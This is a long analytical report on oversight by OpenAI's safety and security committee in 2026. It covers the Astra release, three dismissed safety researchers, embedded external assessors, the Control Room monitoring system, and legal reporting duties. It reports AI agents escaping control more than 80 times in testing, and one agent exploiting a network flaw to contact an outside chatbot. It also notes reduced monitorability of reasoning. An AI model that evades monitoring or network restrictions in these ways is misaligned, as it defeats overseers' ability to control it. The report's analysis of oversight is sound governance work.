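OpenAI's announcement named only Kolter and Christiano as committee members. O'Brien had described a panel of four in November 2025, including Nakasone, and Inside Philanthropy still listed D'Angelo as a member in the summer of 2026. No departure is publicly known, so the committee in December 2026 most likely consists of these five people:

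| Member | On the committee since | Background | Position on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Machine learning professor | Non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | Director |
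| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Non-voting observer |

Company directors still hold three of the five seats. Christiano's expertise is most useful for cases like the Hugging Face incident, in which the models themselves misbehaved. The committee still depends mainly on Nakasone for expertise in protecting a network from spies or dishonest employees.

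### The release of Astra

Just before Christiano arrived, OpenAI decided to release Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company had warned on August 18 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that it did, and the company released the model within days.

According to Ammon News, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. There is no public account of how it used that authority for Astra, including whether it demanded changes to the safeguards or approved them as presented. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for Kolter's views on the summer's security incidents.

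The members had no finished standard for Critical models, because the Preparedness Framework did not yet include one. OpenAI had intended to add one before any model reached that level, and it promised the revision on August 18. Constantin (2026) reported the plan that day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, along with an estimate that OpenAI's new monitoring would increase its computing use by about 20 percent.

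OpenAI instead set out safeguards for Astra in its September post. Not For Private Gain listed the announced measures, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights. It objected that OpenAI was improvising them "at the moment of need". Although the measures may have been good, a company that writes the standard after building the model can easily write one that the model already meets, and directors are then less likely to notice what is missing.

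No revised framework seems to have appeared by early December. The April 2025 version therefore still applies, although OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year.

### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini.

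A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter gave a separate explanation for each of them.

They wrote that Korbak had done his best to follow OpenAI's policies on talking to outsiders while the company was still developing them. Korbak said separately that talking to METR had been his job, and that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

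Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models' reasoning readable. The letter states that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. It does not name the board members. If any of them sat on the committee, at least one committee member already knew something about the work that may have led to his dismissal.

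Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to end the access.

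All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique used in Astra that could make the model harder to monitor. They had also heard rumors about a shared memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

#### The three requests

First, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had said on September 12 that independent evaluators would get ongoing access like that of employees. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see.

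Their second request was that OpenAI not go ahead with any development that would make models harder to monitor. Monitoring depends heavily on the reasoning that models write out. According to the letter, Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models". This is first-hand evidence that the problem was real, whether or not the article's account of the technique is accurate. The committee would have had good reason to ask about the drop before Astra's release.

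They also wanted OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no details. It also did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident, as Forlini reported. That conflicts with what Korbak says he was told.

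The committee has not answered publicly. Employers often have legal reasons for not discussing dismissals, so OpenAI's silence on the details is not evidence that it has no details to give. The three had an obvious interest in presenting themselves well, but much of their account could be checked. OpenAI should have Wang's requests to IT, the time she opened the message, Korbak's correspondence with METR and the documents Balesni shared. A committee member could probably establish within a few days whether the letter is broadly accurate.

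### Access rules and open safety work

The committee recommended tighter information segmentation in 2024. A company that segments its information has to enforce the divisions, and it cannot let every researcher decide which secrets to share outside the company. A well-meaning researcher can misjudge what a competitor would find useful. Details of an unfinished security investigation are especially sensitive because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

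Safety researchers, however, often need to share this kind of information. To study the July attack, METR needed internal records and someone to explain them. The same message to METR could be part of an authorized investigation or a leak, depending on what the company had approved. If the rules are unclear and the penalty is dismissal, cautious employees will share as little as possible. Outside investigators and those who rely on them, including the committee, will then learn less.

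OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Like Balesni, he said he had removed sensitive material before sharing a document with outsiders. OpenAI's researchers still did not have a rule they all understood in 2026, even after the committee's review.

OpenAI could make its rules clearer without weakening security. It could name the outside organizations its staff may work with, list the material that always needs approval, and record each approval. Employees would know what was allowed, and the company would have a stronger case against anyone who broke the rules.

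By Wang's account, she kept a permission she no longer needed, and it gave her access to an executive's mail. If that is right, it was an ordinary failure of access control, and dismissing the employee who reported it would give others a reason to keep quiet about similar mistakes. OpenAI has not confirmed her account and says the violations formed a pattern.

Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral. The committee is meant to help answer this objection, and it would do so more convincingly if staff could see that it had looked into the dismissals.

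### A recorder in a conference room

On October 9, the day after the letter appeared, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026) that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

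If the accusation is true, this was a more deliberate act than anything OpenAI is known to have alleged against the three researchers. It would also have avoided most of the protections the committee recommended. Segmentation limits which files an employee can open, but executives in a meeting may discuss any of the company's projects. A recorder that saves sound to its own memory sends nothing over the network, so the security operations team would have no alert to investigate. The defenses are physical, such as limiting who can enter the room and searching it for devices.

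OpenAI's assurance about model weights is welcome, but a microphone would not pick up weights. The greater risk is that it would reveal research methods and plans.

### The embedded assessments

In November OpenAI met the letter's first request, at least in part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's inclusion means that the worst outcome feared in the letter, an end to OpenAI's partnership with METR, did not happen.

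According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of what it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged |
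| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, samples of its actions, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests |

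The arrangements differ in length and purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's project lasts six weeks from early December, and a larger one is planned for 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has opened to it, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

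#### Limits on access and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce staff can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices. OpenAI can also reject individual Transluce staff on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because people who work on site with unreleased models become insiders.

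Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the text first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, since an internal research model caused most of the damage in July.

Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test, OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo found other evidence. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

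These terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the same complaint from many safety researchers. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it and the partners were credible. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

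OpenAI broke the promise as Altman had worded it, at least for this first phase, but the assessors will still see far more than outsiders normally do.

#### The committee's role

Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the committee and, if that fails, to the committee directly. Transluce does not say whether the committee can order the company to open a file or restore a deleted passage, or how quickly it must respond, though a month's delay would make an answer much less useful in a six-week project.

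The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, presumably including results on internal models that the public will not see. This would be the first known case of outsiders promising in advance to send the committee findings that management had not edited. The terms announced by Apollo, Goodfire and METR are less clear about whether they will do the same.

All four assessments concern the behavior of models and OpenAI's ability to monitor it. None is designed to find out how many employees can copy the weights or who reads the logs of an executive's account, so the committee would need a different kind of assessor to learn those things.

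### OpenAI's account of November 18

Two days after naming the assessors, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage and that the committee oversees them.

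This gives the committee a stated role in research and internal use, whereas its earlier public role mostly concerned releases. But "oversees" is vague, and the summary mentions no decision that requires the committee's agreement.

Internal use is the stage most relevant to the 2024 security recommendations. OpenAI lets employees try a model in their daily work before releasing it to the public. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which is much the same access an employee has. OpenAI says it monitors all such use of its most advanced models and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

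For research, OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection and has built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or monitor. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

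That was faster than in July, but much longer than OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts. Either OpenAI did not put an unauthorized internet connection in that category, or its staff missed the limit within a month of the company introducing it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent points in the network. It now stops a task automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

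OpenAI also promises to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it causes harm, and to disclose it outside the company where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

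## What the committee can learn and what must be reported

Nearly all of the committee's information about OpenAI comes from people who work for the company.

### How information reaches the committee

The committee learns mainly from briefings by company leaders, who choose what to include. It can also demand a report on a subject it selects, but that power helps only if the members know enough to ask, and a director who has never heard of the agents' message board will not request a report on it.

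Members can hear another account of events from the safety and security teams, but those teams keep changing. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI closed in about two years, most recently the Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The head of safety systems also announced a departure days before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. Even when OpenAI moves a closed team's research elsewhere, as it did with the Superalignment team's, the closure breaks up working relationships. A director who visits a few times a year needs those relationships to get frank answers.

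Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, can observe the company's board meetings without a manager's invitation, so executives would find it hard to exclude him. Paul Christiano also observes the board, but the memorandum with California guarantees that right only to the chair. The committee's other members probably hear the same discussions in their role as company directors.

Employees can also complain through the whistleblower hotline or in an open letter, as the three dismissed researchers did. The public does not know how many hotline reports about security have reached the directors.

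### Staff, money and technical access

Bret Taylor testified at trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." This accurately describes who does the daily work, but the committee is supposed to check that work, and it is hard to check the work of thousands of people without any staff.

There is still no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The nonprofit's best-known 2026 hires run grant programs. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, leads the work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads life sciences. In September 2026 the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to give the nonprofit the people and resources it needs.

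The word "potentially" is right because the agreement on staff and services is unpublished, and the company could have lent the committee analysts without announcing it. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum by claiming that it requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The clause obliges the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and it does not mention the committee. If the nonprofit has never asked for analysts, the company may not have broken any promise.

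In March 2026 the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A hypothetical $5 million outside security audit would use half a percent of that, so lack of money is no longer a reason to go without one, as it might have been in 2024. But the committee has no published budget, so its members may need the full board's approval to hire an auditor.

OpenAI has not said whether any committee member can see access logs or try out an unreleased model. The resources clause covers OpenAI's research, models and employees, and the list is not exhaustive, so the nonprofit could probably use it to ask for the logs.

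### How the committee could miss misuse by executives

A security briefing's statement that nobody gained unauthorized access to model weights last quarter could be true even if an executive had copied the weights for private use, because the executive may have been authorized to open them. Most security reports deal with people who get in without permission. To detect misuse by someone who has permission, somebody has to look at what that person did and ask why.

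Security staff are best placed to ask about unusual activity on an account. But if an analyst reported something strange about an executive's account, the manager who received the report might also prepare the committee's briefing. The manager could leave the report out to protect the executive, or because they honestly accepted an innocent explanation. Either way, the directors would see a summary of thousands of accounts with nothing unusual in it. Part-time directors with an afternoon to cover several new models are unlikely to ask about one account.

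#### Direct access to logs

Giving the directors a password to the logging system would not help much, since large companies record far more events than five people could read. A workable arrangement would need several parts:

1. The system copies each record of access to sensitive models to separate storage as soon as it is made. The company's executives and administrators cannot change or delete the copy.
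2. An analyst employed by the nonprofit runs a few fixed reports, such as every use of unreleased weights by a senior executive, every emergency grant of access and every occasion when someone switched off logging.
3. The analyst takes anything unexplained to the committee before management sees it.
4. The members ask the executive for a reason and check the answer with someone else.

The committee would then no longer depend on an administrator or a manager to come forward. If an executive had someone turn off logging, the resulting gap would appear in a report.

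One drawback is that the copy would be valuable to a spy, so someone would have to protect it. The nonprofit's analyst would also become another insider. Logs also do not show what people do with what they have learned. If an executive reads about a new training method and describes it to a friend, the log will show only an ordinary visit to a document.

#### An independent audit

An auditor can test things that can't be determined from the logs alone, such as whether the logs are complete. The auditor might use a test account to copy a harmless file, then check whether the copying appears in the logs and whether anyone responds. The auditor could also compare the list of people with access to model weights against their current jobs. But an audit covers only the period when it is done and only what the contract allows. If management chose the auditor and wrote the contract, it might exclude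 executives' accounts.

US rules for listed companies address this problem in accounting. The audit committee, not management, hires and oversees the outside auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and it must have a way to receive confidential complaints from employees about accounting. OpenAI's safety committee has no comparable published rights over security. OpenAI's embedded assessors are the closest equivalent to outside auditors, but they assess the behavior of models rather than that of executives.

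### From the committee to the board and the attorneys general

The committee's members belong to the nonprofit's board, which now has 11 directors, so they can take a concern straight to the other directors. But nine of the 11, including Altman, are also directors of the company, so a report to the full board about an executive would reach the company's leadership immediately unless the board met without Altman.

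The members would probably also need the other directors' help. Only the nonprofit's board can remove a company director on the nonprofit's behalf, and if the committee still has five members, they are one vote short of a majority of the 11 directors. At least one member shares business interests with the executives. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and committee member Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. D'Angelo's company Quora is also a major OpenAI customer, as Not For Private Gain noted. This doesn't show that D'Angelo has been lenient with anyone, but an outside audit would be more convincing than his assurance.

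The memorandum requires OpenAI's senior managers to be available to meet with California every quarter, and the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. The safety committee does not have to attend. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations", but the memorandum does not specifically require it to report break-ins to the California Attorney General. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review major transactions, such as a change of control, so it cannot use that clause to fund a security audit.

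California did not get the information it wanted about the Hugging Face attack through these arrangements. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, 2026, and sued both the nonprofit and the company on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. The state is seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

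According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarized this as an accusation of stonewalling. No court has tested the claim yet, and companies often have legitimate legal grounds for redactions.

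According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If the committee had the full list, its members knew of about three times as many incidents as the public did. If they first learned the number from the complaint, the company's reporting to them had failed badly. The lawsuit may show which is true, because the nonprofit is a defendant and the state can ask for the committee's records.

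Other states have had less information. OpenAI was testing an experimental model internally and never meant to release it, but in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of attorneys general alleges that OpenAI "released" the model in July 2026.

### The annual mission report

The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward its mission. The restructuring agreements require no other regular public report. Not For Private Gain found in early September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet published one. On November 10, the latest items in OpenAI's *Recent news* included product launches but no mission report, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

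More than a year has passed since the restructuring, so the report is probably late. The memorandum sets no date, however, and OpenAI could argue that "annually" gives it until the end of 2026. The memorandum also does not require the report to mention the committee or security, so a report covering only medical research and grants would comply.

Not For Private Gain therefore set out eight topics that the first report should cover. Most of them concern the committee. The group asked OpenAI to disclose:

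- the contract language that defines which decisions count as "safety and security"
- when and why the committee delayed models or required other measures, what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
- figures for the money, staff and technology the company has given it
- how the company told it about each incident and what it did in response
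- how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between them, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers
- whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock listing

These are modest requests, though OpenAI might have to withhold some details of an incident until it fixed the weakness. The figures would be especially useful because readers could compare them from year to year. But OpenAI writes the mission report, so it would be describing its own overseer. A separate statement signed by the committee's members would be more credible.

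### Directors' duties in Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit and company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines how hard their directors must try to stay informed. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important information to them. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore it or its warnings.

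Courts expect directors to put the most effort into overseeing risks central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), stockholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed.

Cybersecurity suits have been harder to win. In 2020, it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software that thousands of organizations installed. Stockholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack came to light. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to board committees, and one of them had received a briefing on it. The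 judge considered the reporting poor but did not think it amounted to bad faith. The stockholders also failed to show that the directors let the company break the law.

OpenAI's directors are fairly safe from liability under that standard. A committee that meets and hears briefings satisfies much of the duty, even if the briefings leave out a lot. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. So the committee could miss an executive's misconduct for years without any of its members being liable.

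The Hugging Face attack somewhat increases the directors' legal risk, because they now know that models have escaped and that staff misread the signs. If they received the same kind of warning again and did nothing, a court could more easily conclude that they had ignored it on purpose.

How the doctrine applies to the nonprofit is less clear. Judges developed it almost entirely in suits by stockholders, and the nonprofit has no stockholders, so in practice an attorney general would have to bring the case. The company's stockholders could sue its directors, but that suit would be about harm to the company, which may be small when the victims are other people.

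### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
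- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior

The first item is so narrow that if a foreign intelligence service copied OpenAI's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the theft. The Hugging Face attack injured no one, so only the fourth item could have applied, and lawyers could argue about whether bypassing network restrictions is deception. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public might never learn that OpenAI had filed one.

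The rules on whistleblowers are more useful to the committee. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, that person is not entitled to see it. Under the memorandum, these reports should reach Kolter too.

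This would not cover every case, because the protection is only for employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and only when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. An administrator who saw an executive using an unreleased model to pick stocks might meet neither condition. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but it does not guarantee that the report will reach a director.

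The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of such a breach. The group said OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. A proven violation could also help a *Caremark* suit, since the SolarWinds stockholders lost partly because they could not point to a law the company had broken.

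OpenAI has since asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53, including by adding independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI could let the committee commission an independent audit without a new law.

### What a stock listing would add

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. It would then be subject to the cybersecurity disclosure rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted in July 2023.

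Under those rules, a listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company cannot unreasonably delay that decision. It can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response, and the US attorney general can allow it to delay disclosure for national security or public safety.

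The rules cover unauthorized activity by insiders as well as outside hackers, so a theft of weights would very likely qualify. It is less clear whether the early 2023 intrusion would have qualified. The test is whether an incident matters to investors, and OpenAI could have argued that the stolen discussions would not affect its revenue.

A listed company must also describe its security governance every year. It has to name any board committee that oversees cybersecurity risk and explain how that committee gets its information, which is what outsiders want to know about OpenAI. But the rule concerns the listed company's own board, and the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, so OpenAI might name the company's Audit & Risk Committee and say little about Kolter's committee.

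The listing documents could reveal more. Companies generally have to file important contracts they have with large shareholders, such as the nonprofit, so the contract containing the committee's approval right could become public, perhaps with redactions.

These rules may change before OpenAI goes public. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the four-day requirement. Enforcement has also weakened. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its case accusing SolarWinds and its security chief of misleading investors about the company's defenses.

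### Security facts that OpenAI could publish

OpenAI can publish safety information before a listing. In a filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international transparency project, it explains that it rates risks by likelihood and impact and compares them with set limits, but it gives no results. OpenAI could generally publish totals, dates and who oversees whom without helping an attacker.

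| Fact to publish once a year | What readers could learn from it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who can copy unreleased weights, to the nearest percent | Whether OpenAI is tightening access | Names, teams and job titles |
| Date and general scope of the last outside security audit, and who chose the auditor | Whether anyone independent has checked recently | Weaknesses not yet fixed |
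| Whether logs cover executives, with a copy they cannot alter | Whether executives face the same checks as other staff | Where the copy is and what triggers an alert |
| Share of the most severe alerts handled within the 30-minute limit | Whether staff act on what they see | Staffing of particular shifts |
| Number of times OpenAI lost control of a model, and how many of these it reported to the committee | Whether bad news reaches the directors | Escape methods that still work |
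| Number of employee reports about security that reached the committee | Whether the hotline works | Anything that could identify the employee |
| Staff and budget that answer only to the committee | Whether its members can check what managers tell them | Home addresses and other personal details |
| Number of security changes the committee required, and how many the company completed | Whether the committee uses its powers | Details of unfinished changes |
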